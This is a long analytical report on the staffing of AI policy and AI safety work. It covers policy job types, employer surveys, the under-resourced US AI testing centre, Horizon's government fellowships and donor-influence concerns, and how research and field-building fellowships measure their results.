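Employers who leave training to others have a particular problem in AI policy, because much of what the work requires is hard to learn outside government. When MATS Research asked policy employers in late 2025 what candidates lacked, they mainly cited knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically able people did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what powers regulators have.

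### Six kinds of job

Suppose a country is considering a law that would make AI companies report serious accidents. A think tank researcher might propose the law after working out which agency should receive the reports. A legislator's aide turns the proposal into a bill and tells the legislator which objections to take seriously. Advocates look for votes and meet the bill's opponents. Once the law passes, civil servants write the detailed rules, including which accidents count as serious. Technical staff at a government AI institute test the model involved in an accident to find out whether the accident could happen again. At the AI company, policy staff comment on the draft rules and later make sure engineers report what the law requires.

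The table gives typical requirements and routes, though many people get in some other way.

| Job | Knowledge it depends on most | Common ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative aide | How a bill becomes law, who can block it, and enough about AI to question a lobbyist | An internship or junior post in a legislator's office, a campaign, or a fellowship |
| Civil servant | The agency's legal powers, budget and procedures | Open competition, a move from another agency, or a fixed-term posting |
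| Technical staff at a government AI institute | How to test AI models and interpret the results | Research or engineering at a university, company or testing nonprofit |
| Think tank researcher | One or two subjects in depth, such as AI chips or China's AI industry | A research fellowship, graduate study, or a government job |
| Advocate | Who makes a decision, what they care about and when they can be persuaded | A legislative office, a political campaign, or a lobbying firm |
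| Policy staff at an AI company | How the company makes decisions and which laws apply to it | Government, law, a think tank, or another job at the company |

Technical and policy jobs overlap. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, gives the example of a scientist at a defence research agency who ends up advising informally on policy. Horizon is a Washington nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work in government offices and think tanks.

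### What employers say candidates lack

The employers MATS interviewed thought reading could teach only part of the job. People can look up an agency's legal powers, but it is much harder to learn from a book which official will quietly hold up a proposal or when a legislator is ready to compromise. The employers wanted people to learn this through internships and mentors in government, and considered a placement in a congressional office or agency far more useful than a policy paper written alone.

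They also wanted people who could explain technical matters in short memos, work with those who disagree and accept partial wins. Analytically strong candidates sometimes struggled because they lacked these social skills. MATS warned that its findings on these roles came from a small sample, as only a minority of its 23 interviews concerned governance.

An earlier survey, Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023), found a slightly different gap. Clarke interviewed a small number of people who hired for research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted staff for what they called policy development, which meant turning a broad aim into a proposal that somebody could carry out. The proposal would specify the office that should act, the legal authority it should use, the technical details of the rule and what might go wrong.

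Few people could do this work, because it requires both judging whether a policy is a good idea and knowing how a particular institution would carry it out. For example, a researcher may be able to argue that governments should monitor large AI training runs but not know which agency could demand the records.

Clarke also found a shortage of technical researchers who could work on badly defined questions, such as how well AI training might work if developers spread it across many small computing clusters. Such questions are harder to give to an outside contractor than clearly defined ones, because part of the work is deciding what to ask.

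Employers told Clarke that junior researchers could focus too much on context about the field. They said newcomers could pick up this context easily, so many hiring processes gave it little weight. They would rather junior researchers knew more about law, the history of regulation and how developers train AI models. Funders looking for grantmakers tend to value context much more. If the employers Clarke spoke to were right, policy organisations should find it easier than funders to hire from outside the field.

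Clarke considered experience in or near the relevant institution very helpful but not strictly necessary, while the employers MATS interviewed saw a lack of government experience as the main gap. Standards may have risen between 2023 and 2025 as governments began to act on AI, but the studies also covered different employers. MATS interviewed government organisations, whereas a reader later pointed out that Clarke's interviews did not include the civil service or Congress.

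Another reader, who works in policy, thought the missing experience was of ordinary workplaces. This reader had judged a contest for AI policy proposals and most often criticised entrants for ignoring the people who would have to follow the rules. Entrants had not considered, for example, whether a small firm could understand a requirement, comply with it and prove that it had. One of the best policy researchers the reader knew had worked in a warehouse.

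It may be easier to teach a policy expert about AI than an AI expert about policy. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon, reached this view around 2019 while recruiting for a think tank at Georgetown University. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalled that technical experts with no policy experience were risky to hire, so the think tank often chose policy people and taught them the basics of AI. Zwetsloot thought government was losing good technical people this way and started Horizon's fellowship to give them a first policy job.

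The spring 2026 review of the field's staffing needs drew on unpublished data that showed high demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. The reviewer was less sure about policy than about any other part of the field, because employers publish so little.

In July 2026 Horizon was recruiting for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people in federal offices as soon as possible and expects them to be useful from their first day. Applicants typically need two to six or more years of relevant experience for the standard level and 10 to 15 or more for the senior level (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). Horizon also added a senior level to its ordinary fellowship for people with about 12 or more years of work experience.

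### Citizenship, clearance and location

Policy experts cannot move between countries as easily as AI researchers, who can do much the same work in Toronto as in London. One of Clarke's readers pointed out that a person who is highly qualified for policy work in the UK may be badly underqualified for it in the United States, India or Finland. The field therefore has many small labour markets for policy staff, and a surplus of candidates in Washington does little to help an employer in Brussels.

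Most US policy jobs in AI also require living in or near Washington. Nearly all Rapid Response Fellowship placements are there, though the fellowship expects a few to be remote or in cities such as San Francisco.

Citizenship requirements also exclude some candidates. Horizon does not sponsor visas for its main fellowship. Permanent residents can apply, but Opportunity Desk notes that fellows who are not US citizens may be ineligible for placements that need a security clearance. The Rapid Response Fellowship accepts only US citizens.

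A security clearance is official permission to see secret information, which a government grants after investigating the person. The US government's technology fellows must all pass a background check, and placements at the White House or Department of Defense often need a higher clearance, according to Presidential Innovation Fellows' *Common questions*. According to Horizon's guide, intelligence agencies generally require a full clearance, often with a polygraph test, and the process can take a year or more. A 12-month fellowship could therefore end before the clearance is granted.

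People who already hold a security clearance have a large advantage, and most of them got it in government, the armed forces or a defence contractor. Candidates without one still have options, because some AI work at the Department of Energy, the Treasury and the standards agency NIST is unclassified.

Some government posts call for a degree in law or public policy, while fellowships tend to be more flexible about degrees. Horizon looks for a doctorate or about three years of relevant work in its mid-level fellows, and applicants need no policy experience. Junior fellows, who typically have no doctorate and less than three years of work experience, can only take six-month placements at think tanks. A recent graduate therefore cannot use this fellowship to get the direct government experience that MATS's employers considered so important.

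### Small institutes with large duties

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. The American one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to NIST, part of the Commerce Department. It has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. At $250,000 per person, that budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

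The center has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, left within days of starting. Sources told the Washington Post that Burns was forced out over earlier work at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). The next director, Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

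In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that political pressure would affect the center's findings, while others thought closer ties might bring it more money and attention. The center has also stopped publishing its research, which gives testers who hope to build a public record of work less reason to join.

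CAISI has few or no job openings. Its careers page, which NIST (2026) updated on 30 September, lists two teams as not hiring. One tests the most advanced models and designs ways to measure an AI agent's partial progress on hard tasks. The other drafts guidelines and manages agreements with AI companies.

This is close to what Arrow and Capron called a social demand shortage. Many people think the center should have more staff, but it has no vacancies on these teams, so training more testers would not enlarge it. Adding positions would take money from Congress. In July Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the center's funding to $100 million, but he withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need, FedScoop reported. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the amendment.

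Federal staff cuts since 2025 did more damage at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. Horizon wrote in mid-2026 that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Meanwhile, a presidential order in June gave the agency a role in designing a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities.

That month the government said it wanted to hire about 600 people to rebuild the agency. In September Cybersecurity Dive reported that hundreds of people had tentative offers but no start date yet. New recruits will need time to learn what the people who left knew.

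Demand can also move quickly from one agency to another. The Treasury had almost no role in AI policy at the start of 2026, but the June order put it in charge of a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Some agencies with important duties under the new directives have few or no full-time AI staff, so Horizon argues that a single expert can make a big difference to what an office can do. Horizon is recruiting for its own fellowship, but the claim is plausible for an office with no AI staff. Because shifts in demand between agencies are hard to predict, it is safer for a newcomer to learn broadly how government works than to learn about one agency in detail.

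Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money away, describes the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and their American counterpart as small teams that need subcontractors or outside experts to carry out even their basic duties (*Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*, 2026). It does not give headcounts.

The EU AI Office is the clearest case, because it gained the power to enforce rules on advanced AI in August 2026. Its duties include dealing with models that manipulate people, but it lacks the capacity to test for manipulation. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, both nonprofits, to help develop and run these tests for the office. Founders Pledge has a reason to stress this gap, because the gap justifies its grants.

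Contractors can start quickly and bring skills that a regulator needs only occasionally. But the regulator needs enough experts of its own to spot a badly designed test. A donor who pays the contractor influences which risks the regulator can examine first, even if nobody intends this.

Britain's institute has far more money than the American one, but Founders Pledge thinks political support for it has weakened, and gave $100,000 to a British think tank for polling and publicity to defend the country's AI safety work. Doubts about the institute's political support may make a skilled engineer with a secure job elsewhere hesitate to join.

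### Fellowships as a first policy job

Horizon runs the best-documented programme for getting technical people into policy. Its 2027 fellows will train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. They will then spend about two months choosing and applying to host organisations with Horizon's help. The host directs the fellow's work, and Horizon pays the salary. Most fellows are placed for 12 months and may be able to renew once.

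Horizon's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), an advertisement for a post running the programme, reports that more than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements between the programme's start in 2022 and January 2026. Horizon was then preparing another 35, its largest group so far. Hosts have included the White House, several federal agencies and congressional offices. Not every fellow works on AI; one in the first group helped the health department run a programme providing free COVID tests and masks.

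Horizon, whose programme is meant to relieve government's shortage of experts, says in the advertisement that its own lack of staff is the biggest obstacle to expanding further. The post offered $90,000 to $110,000 or more, including healthcare and retirement contributions, and competitive applicants would probably need only one or two years of experience.

Horizon has also raised fellows' pay. Most received a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, and fellows at the same level will get $130,000 in 2027, about 24% more. Junior pay rose from $70,000 to $78,000. Rapid Response fellows get $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior ones start at $250,000.

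In 2023 Zwetsloot argued against paying fellows too much, because high pay could attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. The higher rates make more sense for filling an urgent gap for a year or two, but they may do less to create permanent civil servants.

Every fellow who looks for a host seems to find one. Horizon reported a 100% placement rate in January, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) puts it at nearly 100%, with most fellows getting several offers. This shows that offices want the fellows, but it doesn't show a shortage at the going wage, because the offices don't have to pay for them. A congressional office that would gladly take a free AI expert might hire a press officer instead if it had $130,000 to spend.

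The jobs fellows take after the fellowship are better evidence, because another employer then has to pay their salaries. Horizon reports that over 90% of its former fellows moved into full-time policy or government jobs. An earlier assessment, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the share at 100% of those who had finished. Employers clearly value people who have completed the programme.

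As with MATS, some of these people would probably have found such jobs anyway. Horizon could estimate how many by following the finalists it narrowly rejected. If 60% of those finalists also had policy jobs two years later, the programme's effect would be about 30 percentage points rather than 90. "Policy jobs" also include posts at think tanks, which may depend on the same donors as the fellowship.

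A second Horizon programme, the Career Accelerator, offers part-time mentoring and training to people who may not be ready for a placement, or who want to move into AI policy from another area. In its first year or so it served more than 60 participants and committed about $400,000 in career grants. It requires no minimum education or work experience, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Horizon planned to take 100 to 150 or more people a year.

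Other fellowships concentrate on research. According to Opportunities for Africans, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, runs a three-month programme that people can do remotely or in Washington after a required 12-day stay in the city. GovAI, a research organisation that began at Yale in 2016, offers a research project under expert guidance through its *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, which is open to people early in their careers and professionals from neighbouring fields. Both programmes can give a newcomer a publication and useful contacts, but they are less suited to the gap MATS's employers described, because a research fellow can study Congress for three months without seeing how a committee changes a bill.

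TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, addresses that gap more directly. These programmes are closely linked. Horizon, for example, has given TechCongress $240,000, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*. In Europe, Talos prepares people for AI policy careers, which is valuable partly because US citizenship and visa rules exclude most Europeans from American government placements.

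The spring 2026 review counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for AI policy and governance work, and guessed that together they produce a few hundred graduates a year. Most received plenty of applications, yet at least a few left places unfilled. As with grantmaking, it is hard to tell whether these programmes lacked good candidates or set their standards too high.

The US government now has its own recruitment programme, Tech Force, which aims to bring in about 1,000 technology specialists for fixed terms, nearly 30 times as many as Horizon's 2026 group. Most will probably not work on AI safety, but the June order directed the programme to expand its cybersecurity hiring, and Horizon expects it to recruit for AI security too.

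### Do donor-funded fellows give donors influence?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. US law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government in this way. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, reported that the three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently helped to unveil a plan for licensing AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

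The critics Politico quoted thought the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies now. Open Philanthropy also had ties to the industry, having committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Lazzaro saw the fellowships as part of an attempt by Silicon Valley to quietly influence officials from the inside.

Think tanks drew similar criticism that month. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several new think tanks working on AI had opened in Washington, and that most had links to effective altruism and donors such as Dustin Moskovitz. An aide could therefore be paid by the same donor who funds the groups whose briefings the aide reads. Even if every author is honest, the aide may mistake agreement among the briefings for independent confirmation.

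The criticism returned in late 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused instead on export controls. These limit sales of advanced chips to China, and many effective altruists support them. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow worked in support of such controls at a House committee and another researched them at the agency that enforces them. After hosting a Horizon fellow, Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill giving American customers priority for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped write it.

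Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place staff in Congress who might write AI laws. But chip export controls reduce chipmakers' sales, so a fellow who promotes them does not benefit the whole industry. Some critics see the fellows as agents of AI companies, and others as agents of a movement that fears AI. The stronger version of the complaint is that an aide paid by a donor should not work on a law the donor cares about, and it does not depend on which critics are right.

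Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for their views and leaves their work entirely to their hosts. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from anyone who seems to want a particular policy in return. By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI or criticising predictions of an AI catastrophe. Zwetsloot said of fellows from AI companies that some former employees are quite critical of the firms they left.

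These replies are a good answer to the charge that donors give fellows orders, and the press reports contain no evidence of such orders. They are weaker on the question of who gets selected, because a donor who wants government to take AI risks more seriously doesn't need to give orders if the programme recruits people who already study those risks. A fellow who hopes to work later at a donor-funded think tank may also avoid offending its donors.

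Horizon's choice of donors matters for the same reason. Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million (39%). Another 46% came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distribute money for other donors, so the totals don't show who those donors were. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government funding, but that policy would still allow gifts from people who became rich from AI shares.

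If all 35 fellows in a group were at the middle level, their pay and benefits would cost about $5.3 million a year at the 2027 rate. That is large for public spending on AI expertise, at more than half of CAISSI's budget, but small compared with lobbying. The five biggest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, by Lazzaro's figures. An office without its own AI expert may rely more on those companies' lobbyists, who have an interest in the result.

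Offices could reduce the conflict by publishing who pays each fellow and which bills the fellow works on, and by keeping fellows away from decisions about their donors' grants or investments. This would be harder in a small office that took a fellow because nobody else there understood AI. Paying for the posts with public money would address the conflict more fully. Zwetsloot has said that fellowships alone are not a long-term solution and that government needs permanent staff with this expertise.

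## What has been done to train and recruit more people, and has it worked?

Outside government too, AI safety has tried to fill its gaps mainly with fellowships, and most of them train researchers. The spring 2026 review of the field's staffing needs projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, many of them in programmes that accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Kairos, a nonprofit that trains newcomers, and Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that hosts many AI safety groups, gave the same range when they announced a new programme in April. They counted only about seven fellowships for other work, such as running programmes or founding organisations, with about 300 fellows in total.

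### Are there really 2,000 research fellows a year?

The two forecasts may share a source, since the reviewer held a fellowship at Constellation, but the programmes' own figures make the range plausible. The largest programme is SPAR, in which newcomers do part-time, remote research under a mentor. Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 people in the latest round, compared with the 309 it reported for autumn 2025. If the spring 2026 round was about as large as the autumn 2025 one, SPAR took around 800 people during the year.

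MATS now runs three cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, or roughly 120 a year. With SPAR, the total is about 1,200 people. Another 17 programmes would need to average about 50 to 75 fellows each to reach the forecast. That average is possible but a little optimistic, because some cohorts have fewer than 20.

Far fewer than 2,000 of these people are new full-time researchers. At least a third are in SPAR, which they can do alongside a job or a degree. Others are counted more than once. In a database of about 650 people from nine fellowships, one in five had done more than one fellowship.

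The largest programmes also accept more than 3% of applicants. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of MATS admissions, reports about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, a rate of about 5.5%. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* gives the rate for summer 2022 as 33%. SPAR had 6,000 applications for at least 500 places, so it accepted about 8%. Smaller programmes can be more selective, and one reports a rate of around 3%. Since people apply to several fellowships, their chance of getting into at least one is higher than their chance at any single programme.

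There are seven or eight research fellows for every fellow training for other work. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred other staff, so the number of trainees per existing worker may be similar in both groups. Employers' inability to fill the other posts is a better argument for training people for them than the imbalance in fellowships. The two organisations estimate that existing programmes lead to only five to ten field-building hires a year.

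### Learning to make grants

A MATS stream run by Coefficient Giving's technical team is the closest thing to an apprenticeship in grantmaking. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, fellows investigate grants with a mentor, write them up, assess incoming proposals and pitch neglected work to possible grantees. They may also help draft a request for proposals by reading the literature and asking many outsiders for their views. Fellows get about as much freedom as a new grantmaker. The team looks for clear writing, good judgement and initiative, and gives research experience slightly less weight for generalists.

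MATS paid its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, for ten weeks ending on 4 December. One of the stream's four mentors joined Coefficient only in May, so the stream in its current form is too new to have a track record.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 34 mentors in strategy and governance, 13 of whom work at Coefficient, so the program also brings newcomers close to grantmakers. Fellows get $8,400 a month for about five months. Most do research on subjects their mentors care about, so a fellow can have a grantmaker as a mentor without ever investigating a grant. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* also lists grantmaking among the preferred experience for applicants.

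Mentoring takes little of grantmakers' time. If all 13 spent two hours a week on a fellow for five months, together they would spend about 550 hours, or a third of one person's working year. That would be worthwhile if it produced even one grantmaker whom Coefficient could not otherwise have hired.

Before Anthropic went public, three people at a writing residency argued for a fellowship solely for grantmaking. They pointed out that anyone can learn about AI policy research from several years of published papers, whereas funders keep most of their reasoning in private documents, partly because they worry about hostile press coverage. A fellow could read those documents and see why the funder turned down a proposal that looked good from outside. The funder could also watch the fellow work for months before deciding whether to offer a job.

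A junior job would give a newcomer the same access to the documents, but a fellowship ends on a fixed date, so a funder can take a chance on someone without having to dismiss them later. A fellow at a single funder will mostly learn that funder's taste, though, which is a drawback when one funder already provides more than half the field's money. Funders could also teach far more people by publishing old write-ups with the sensitive parts removed.

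One reader, like the former head of CAIP, suggested bringing in experienced grantmakers from other fields, and thought it would be quicker to teach them about AI safety than to train grantmakers from scratch. Another person partly agreed, but thought that knowledge of AI safety matters more when a grantmaker has to create new organisations.

Fellows have begun to learn grantmaking at Coefficient, but nobody seems to have started a programme for experienced grantmakers from elsewhere. Brooks is exploring a training cohort on the grantmaking.ai platform, where newcomers can already review proposals in public. Those who review well might later get a regranting budget. This route would be open to far more people than a fellowship, although reviewers on a public site don't see the confidential references a foundation's staff rely on.

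People who finish such training may still have trouble finding a job. The November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* listed no open roles at Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures or Astralis. It listed 15 at the OpenAI Foundation, and the two most relevant to AI safety were in its AI resilience team. Funders often hire in rounds and may make offers to good fellows without advertising. But if Coefficient is as short of grantmakers as it says, it should want to hire several people from its own stream soon.

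### Programmes for organisers, managers and founders

In April, Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency for generalists, their term for people who run programmes, support leaders or start organisations. Residents spend the first weeks meeting people in the field and refining a proposal, then carry out a project with a budget and an experienced adviser.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first group's work. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, found that new managers typically get no training, and piloted workshops for them. Two residents worked as chiefs of staff, one for a new organisation that needed to write job descriptions and find candidates. Others organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals and an eight-day course in Washington for technical people interested in policy.

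Well over half of the residents worked on recruiting, training or matching other people. This makes sense if the field lacks ways in for newcomers, but some of the people they recruit will need to do other kinds of work. The organisers hope that most residents who want a job will have one within 12 months, so the results will not be clear until late summer 2027.

Astra has also offered a few field-building places. One participant, who wrote the spring 2026 review, says it gave them six months of full-time training, a mentor and useful contacts. They could not imagine entering field-building from outside AI safety without something similar.

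In autumn 2026 MATS added its own track for founders and field-builders. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, the mentors include founders, investors and the heads of existing organisations. For one stream, MATS asks for a strong record outside AI safety, such as five years at a top consultancy with unusually fast promotion, or experience running a fellowship. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes another stream, in which fellows might write a guide for researchers who are new to leading teams, or revamp Resolution's grantmaking.

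Gen Stream, at the other end of the scale, is a one-week course in London for about 15 junior people. Participants complete an individual work trial and then build something for a partner organisation. Gen Stream has run a pilot, but according to its website, a cohort may not go ahead without enough suitable applicants.

Kairos also runs Pathfinder, a programme that funds university AI safety groups and pairs their leaders with more experienced organisers. It has grown from supporting 15 student organisers a semester to more than 100. Most of these students still intend to become researchers, so Pathfinder adds fewer managers and field-builders than its size suggests.

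It may also do little to widen the range of people who enter the field, because Kairos plans to start more groups at "top universities". A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* noted that the four young recruits Muehlhauser gave as examples all went to Harvard or Oxford. Graduates of other universities may find those examples less encouraging.

Coefficient has given Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos grew from three people in January 2026 to 12 and wants 18 by the end of the year. It had ten roles open when it announced the grant. Training programmes need the same kinds of people they are meant to supply, so at least at first they add to the demand.

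Founders can also apply to incubators, which help new organisations with strategy, hiring and fundraising. These include Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and programmes at Constellation and at BlueDot Impact, a provider of AI safety courses. Kairos thinks founders of non-technical projects get too little support and plans to open an incubator for them in early 2027.

The spring 2026 review found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. The reviewer guessed that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year, and knew of no incubator that had reported too few good applicants. Incubators often want proof of ability, which people usually get through research fellowships, so incubators may be turning away some of the organisers they need. They could help settle the question by publishing how many applicants they reject and why.

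### Help for experienced professionals

Successif, High Impact Professionals and Consultants for Impact advise experienced people who want to move into AI safety or other work they consider valuable. The advice can help a hospital manager or a consultant find out which jobs exist, but it cannot give them a track record in the field. One Successif adviser said clients often ask how likely fellowships are to lead to AI safety jobs. Anyone who gives up a senior post for a fellowship takes a considerable risk with little published evidence to guide them.

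Some programmes suit this group better. Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight* describes a year-long salaried residency for experienced researchers, entrepreneurs and others. Astra's strategy stream accepts mid-career applicants from policy, law and national security, but Constellation wants them to have already had meaningful contact with AI safety, for example through another fellowship. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, an advertisement for someone to run such programmes, lists a pilot for senior visitors only as a possible first-year project.

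Two Generator residents organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals, held in Berkeley in September 2026. Three days are much easier than a fellowship to fit around a job and children. The workshop also offered introductions to employers and information about grants for changing careers. Coefficient handed its own programme of such grants to BlueDot that month.

Most of this support is new. The table covers programmes aimed at the scarcer jobs and leaves out the research fellowships.

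| Programme | Length | Mainly for | Results for these jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's stream in MATS | 10 weeks | Junior grantmakers | None published |
| MATS founding and field-building track | 10 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months | Founders and organisers | First cohort ended in December 2026 |
| Generator Residency | 11 weeks, with a possible extension of 3 months | Generalists | 27 residents; job results due in 2027 |
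| Gen Stream | 1 week | Junior generalists | None published |
| Constellation Residency | 1 year | Experienced professionals | None published |

### What an 80% placement rate can show

Older fellowships have reported more results. MATS reports a placement rate of about 80% for people who graduated before 2025, and says that 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Astra reports a placement rate of over 80% for its first cohort.

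*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), by an evaluator new to AI safety, examined how 17 programmes measure their results. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. After reading it, ML4Good, a training programme not among the 17, published its own assessment with a response rate and a cost per outcome, and said it would try to follow rejected applicants from its next cohort.

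A placement adds to the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows find AI safety jobs, but 50 of those 80 would have done so without the fellowship. If equally good candidates would have filled 20 of the other 30 jobs, the fellowship has added ten people to the field.

The second condition matters less for the scarce jobs. If all 30 posts would otherwise have stayed empty, the programme has added 30 people. A fellowship that produces a few good managers could therefore do more than one that places dozens of junior researchers, even if it places a much smaller share of its fellows.

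Many MATS fellows would probably have entered the field anyway. In an alumni survey with a 46% response rate, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. According to the analysis of MATS's admissions, its more recent alumni survey may also be biased because it attracted engaged and successful people. Former fellows' guesses about what they would have done without the programme are weak evidence in any case.

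Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the program mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers faster, whether or not they would have got there eventually. In a survey from about two years earlier, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. A higher figure, 78%, includes both people who thought their publication would "probably" not have happened without MATS and people who thought this was only possible.

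Kidd also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, as saying that it would not exist without MATS. Bergal writes in her essay on field-building that Hobbhahn was already doing AI safety research on a grant before he joined MATS, so MATS didn't bring him into the field. But his account is good evidence that it helped create an organisation, which may matter more.

### How a programme could find out

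Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes compare applicants who narrowly missed a place with fellows who narrowly got in, which Horizon could do. Luck plays a large part in who gets a place near the cut-off, so the two groups should be alike in most other ways. An evaluator could look up both groups 18 months later and count how many people in each work full-time in AI safety, without relying on a survey.

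In MATS's own data from three cohorts, applications explained roughly a quarter or less of the variation in mentors' later ratings, which supports the idea that small differences between applications mean little. MATS also put about 63 people on a waiting list for summer 2026. Those who never got a place would be a natural comparison group.

One cohort would be too small to measure the effect precisely. If around 70% of each group ended up in AI safety, a comparison of 63 fellows with 63 people from the waiting list would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Combining three cohorts of this size would reduce it to about nine, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. This is why Thomas-Walters would prefer several programmes to pool their data.

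Some readers suggested going further and choosing among the best applicants by lottery. Kidd objected that MATS's mentors are volunteers who insist on picking their own fellows, and that a worse match could waste a top researcher's time when the field may have only a few years left. This is a reasonable objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to the near-miss comparison, which would not change who gets in.

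A better objection is that the comparison leaves out the strongest fellows, because no comparable applicants are rejected. An organiser from ML4Good thought the best three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both could be right, because someone who would have become a researcher anyway might found an organisation only after meeting a co-founder on a fellowship.

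Kidd says Coefficient has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and never shared them. They could contain good evidence, but Coefficient funds MATS, so it would be judging its own decisions. Publishing even a summary would help applicants and other donors.

### How many graduates became grantmakers or managers?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people have moved from training programmes into these jobs, but individual cases are easy to find. Catherine Brewer did two research fellowships, at ERA and GovAI, before joining Coefficient. Max Nadeau attended a retreat, taught on a machine-learning course at Redwood and then interned there, and Ajeya Cotra offered him a grantmaking job when he graduated. Kidd took part in the MATS pilot, sent an organiser a document on how he would improve the programme, and soon joined the team. In a piece for MATS, he says its former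 staff have gone on to relaunch Astra and to manage Anthropic's outside partnerships on AI safety.

Research fellowships can therefore produce grantmakers and managers even when they aren't designed to. Someone could measure how often this happens by looking up the current job titles of the roughly 650 people in the database of fellowship participants, which would take about 20 hours at two minutes each. They could also count people who run a team without having "manager" in their title.

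In 2023 Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on reducing catastrophic risks what had influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation the team was funding among their four most important influences. University groups were named most often, by 25%, while MATS, which was then small and new, was named by only 2%.

The survey provides some evidence for supporting student groups, but it left out people who went to the same meetings and then chose another career. It also covered all kinds of work on catastrophic risk, so it cannot show which programmes are good at producing managers.

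More recently, Kairos counted around 80 former participants in its programmes who were in full-time roles at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for them, and staff checked the results by hand. Kairos calls this a conservative estimate and believes it deserves most of the credit in many of these cases, partly because those people had taken part in no other programme. It does not say how many became researchers.

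### Longer trials or shorter ones?

The employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted to observe candidates for longer before hiring them. They thought a three-month project was often too short to tell whether a researcher works well independently or only under close supervision. Some also wanted four-week work trials, which MATS thought would let employers assess four to five times as many people.

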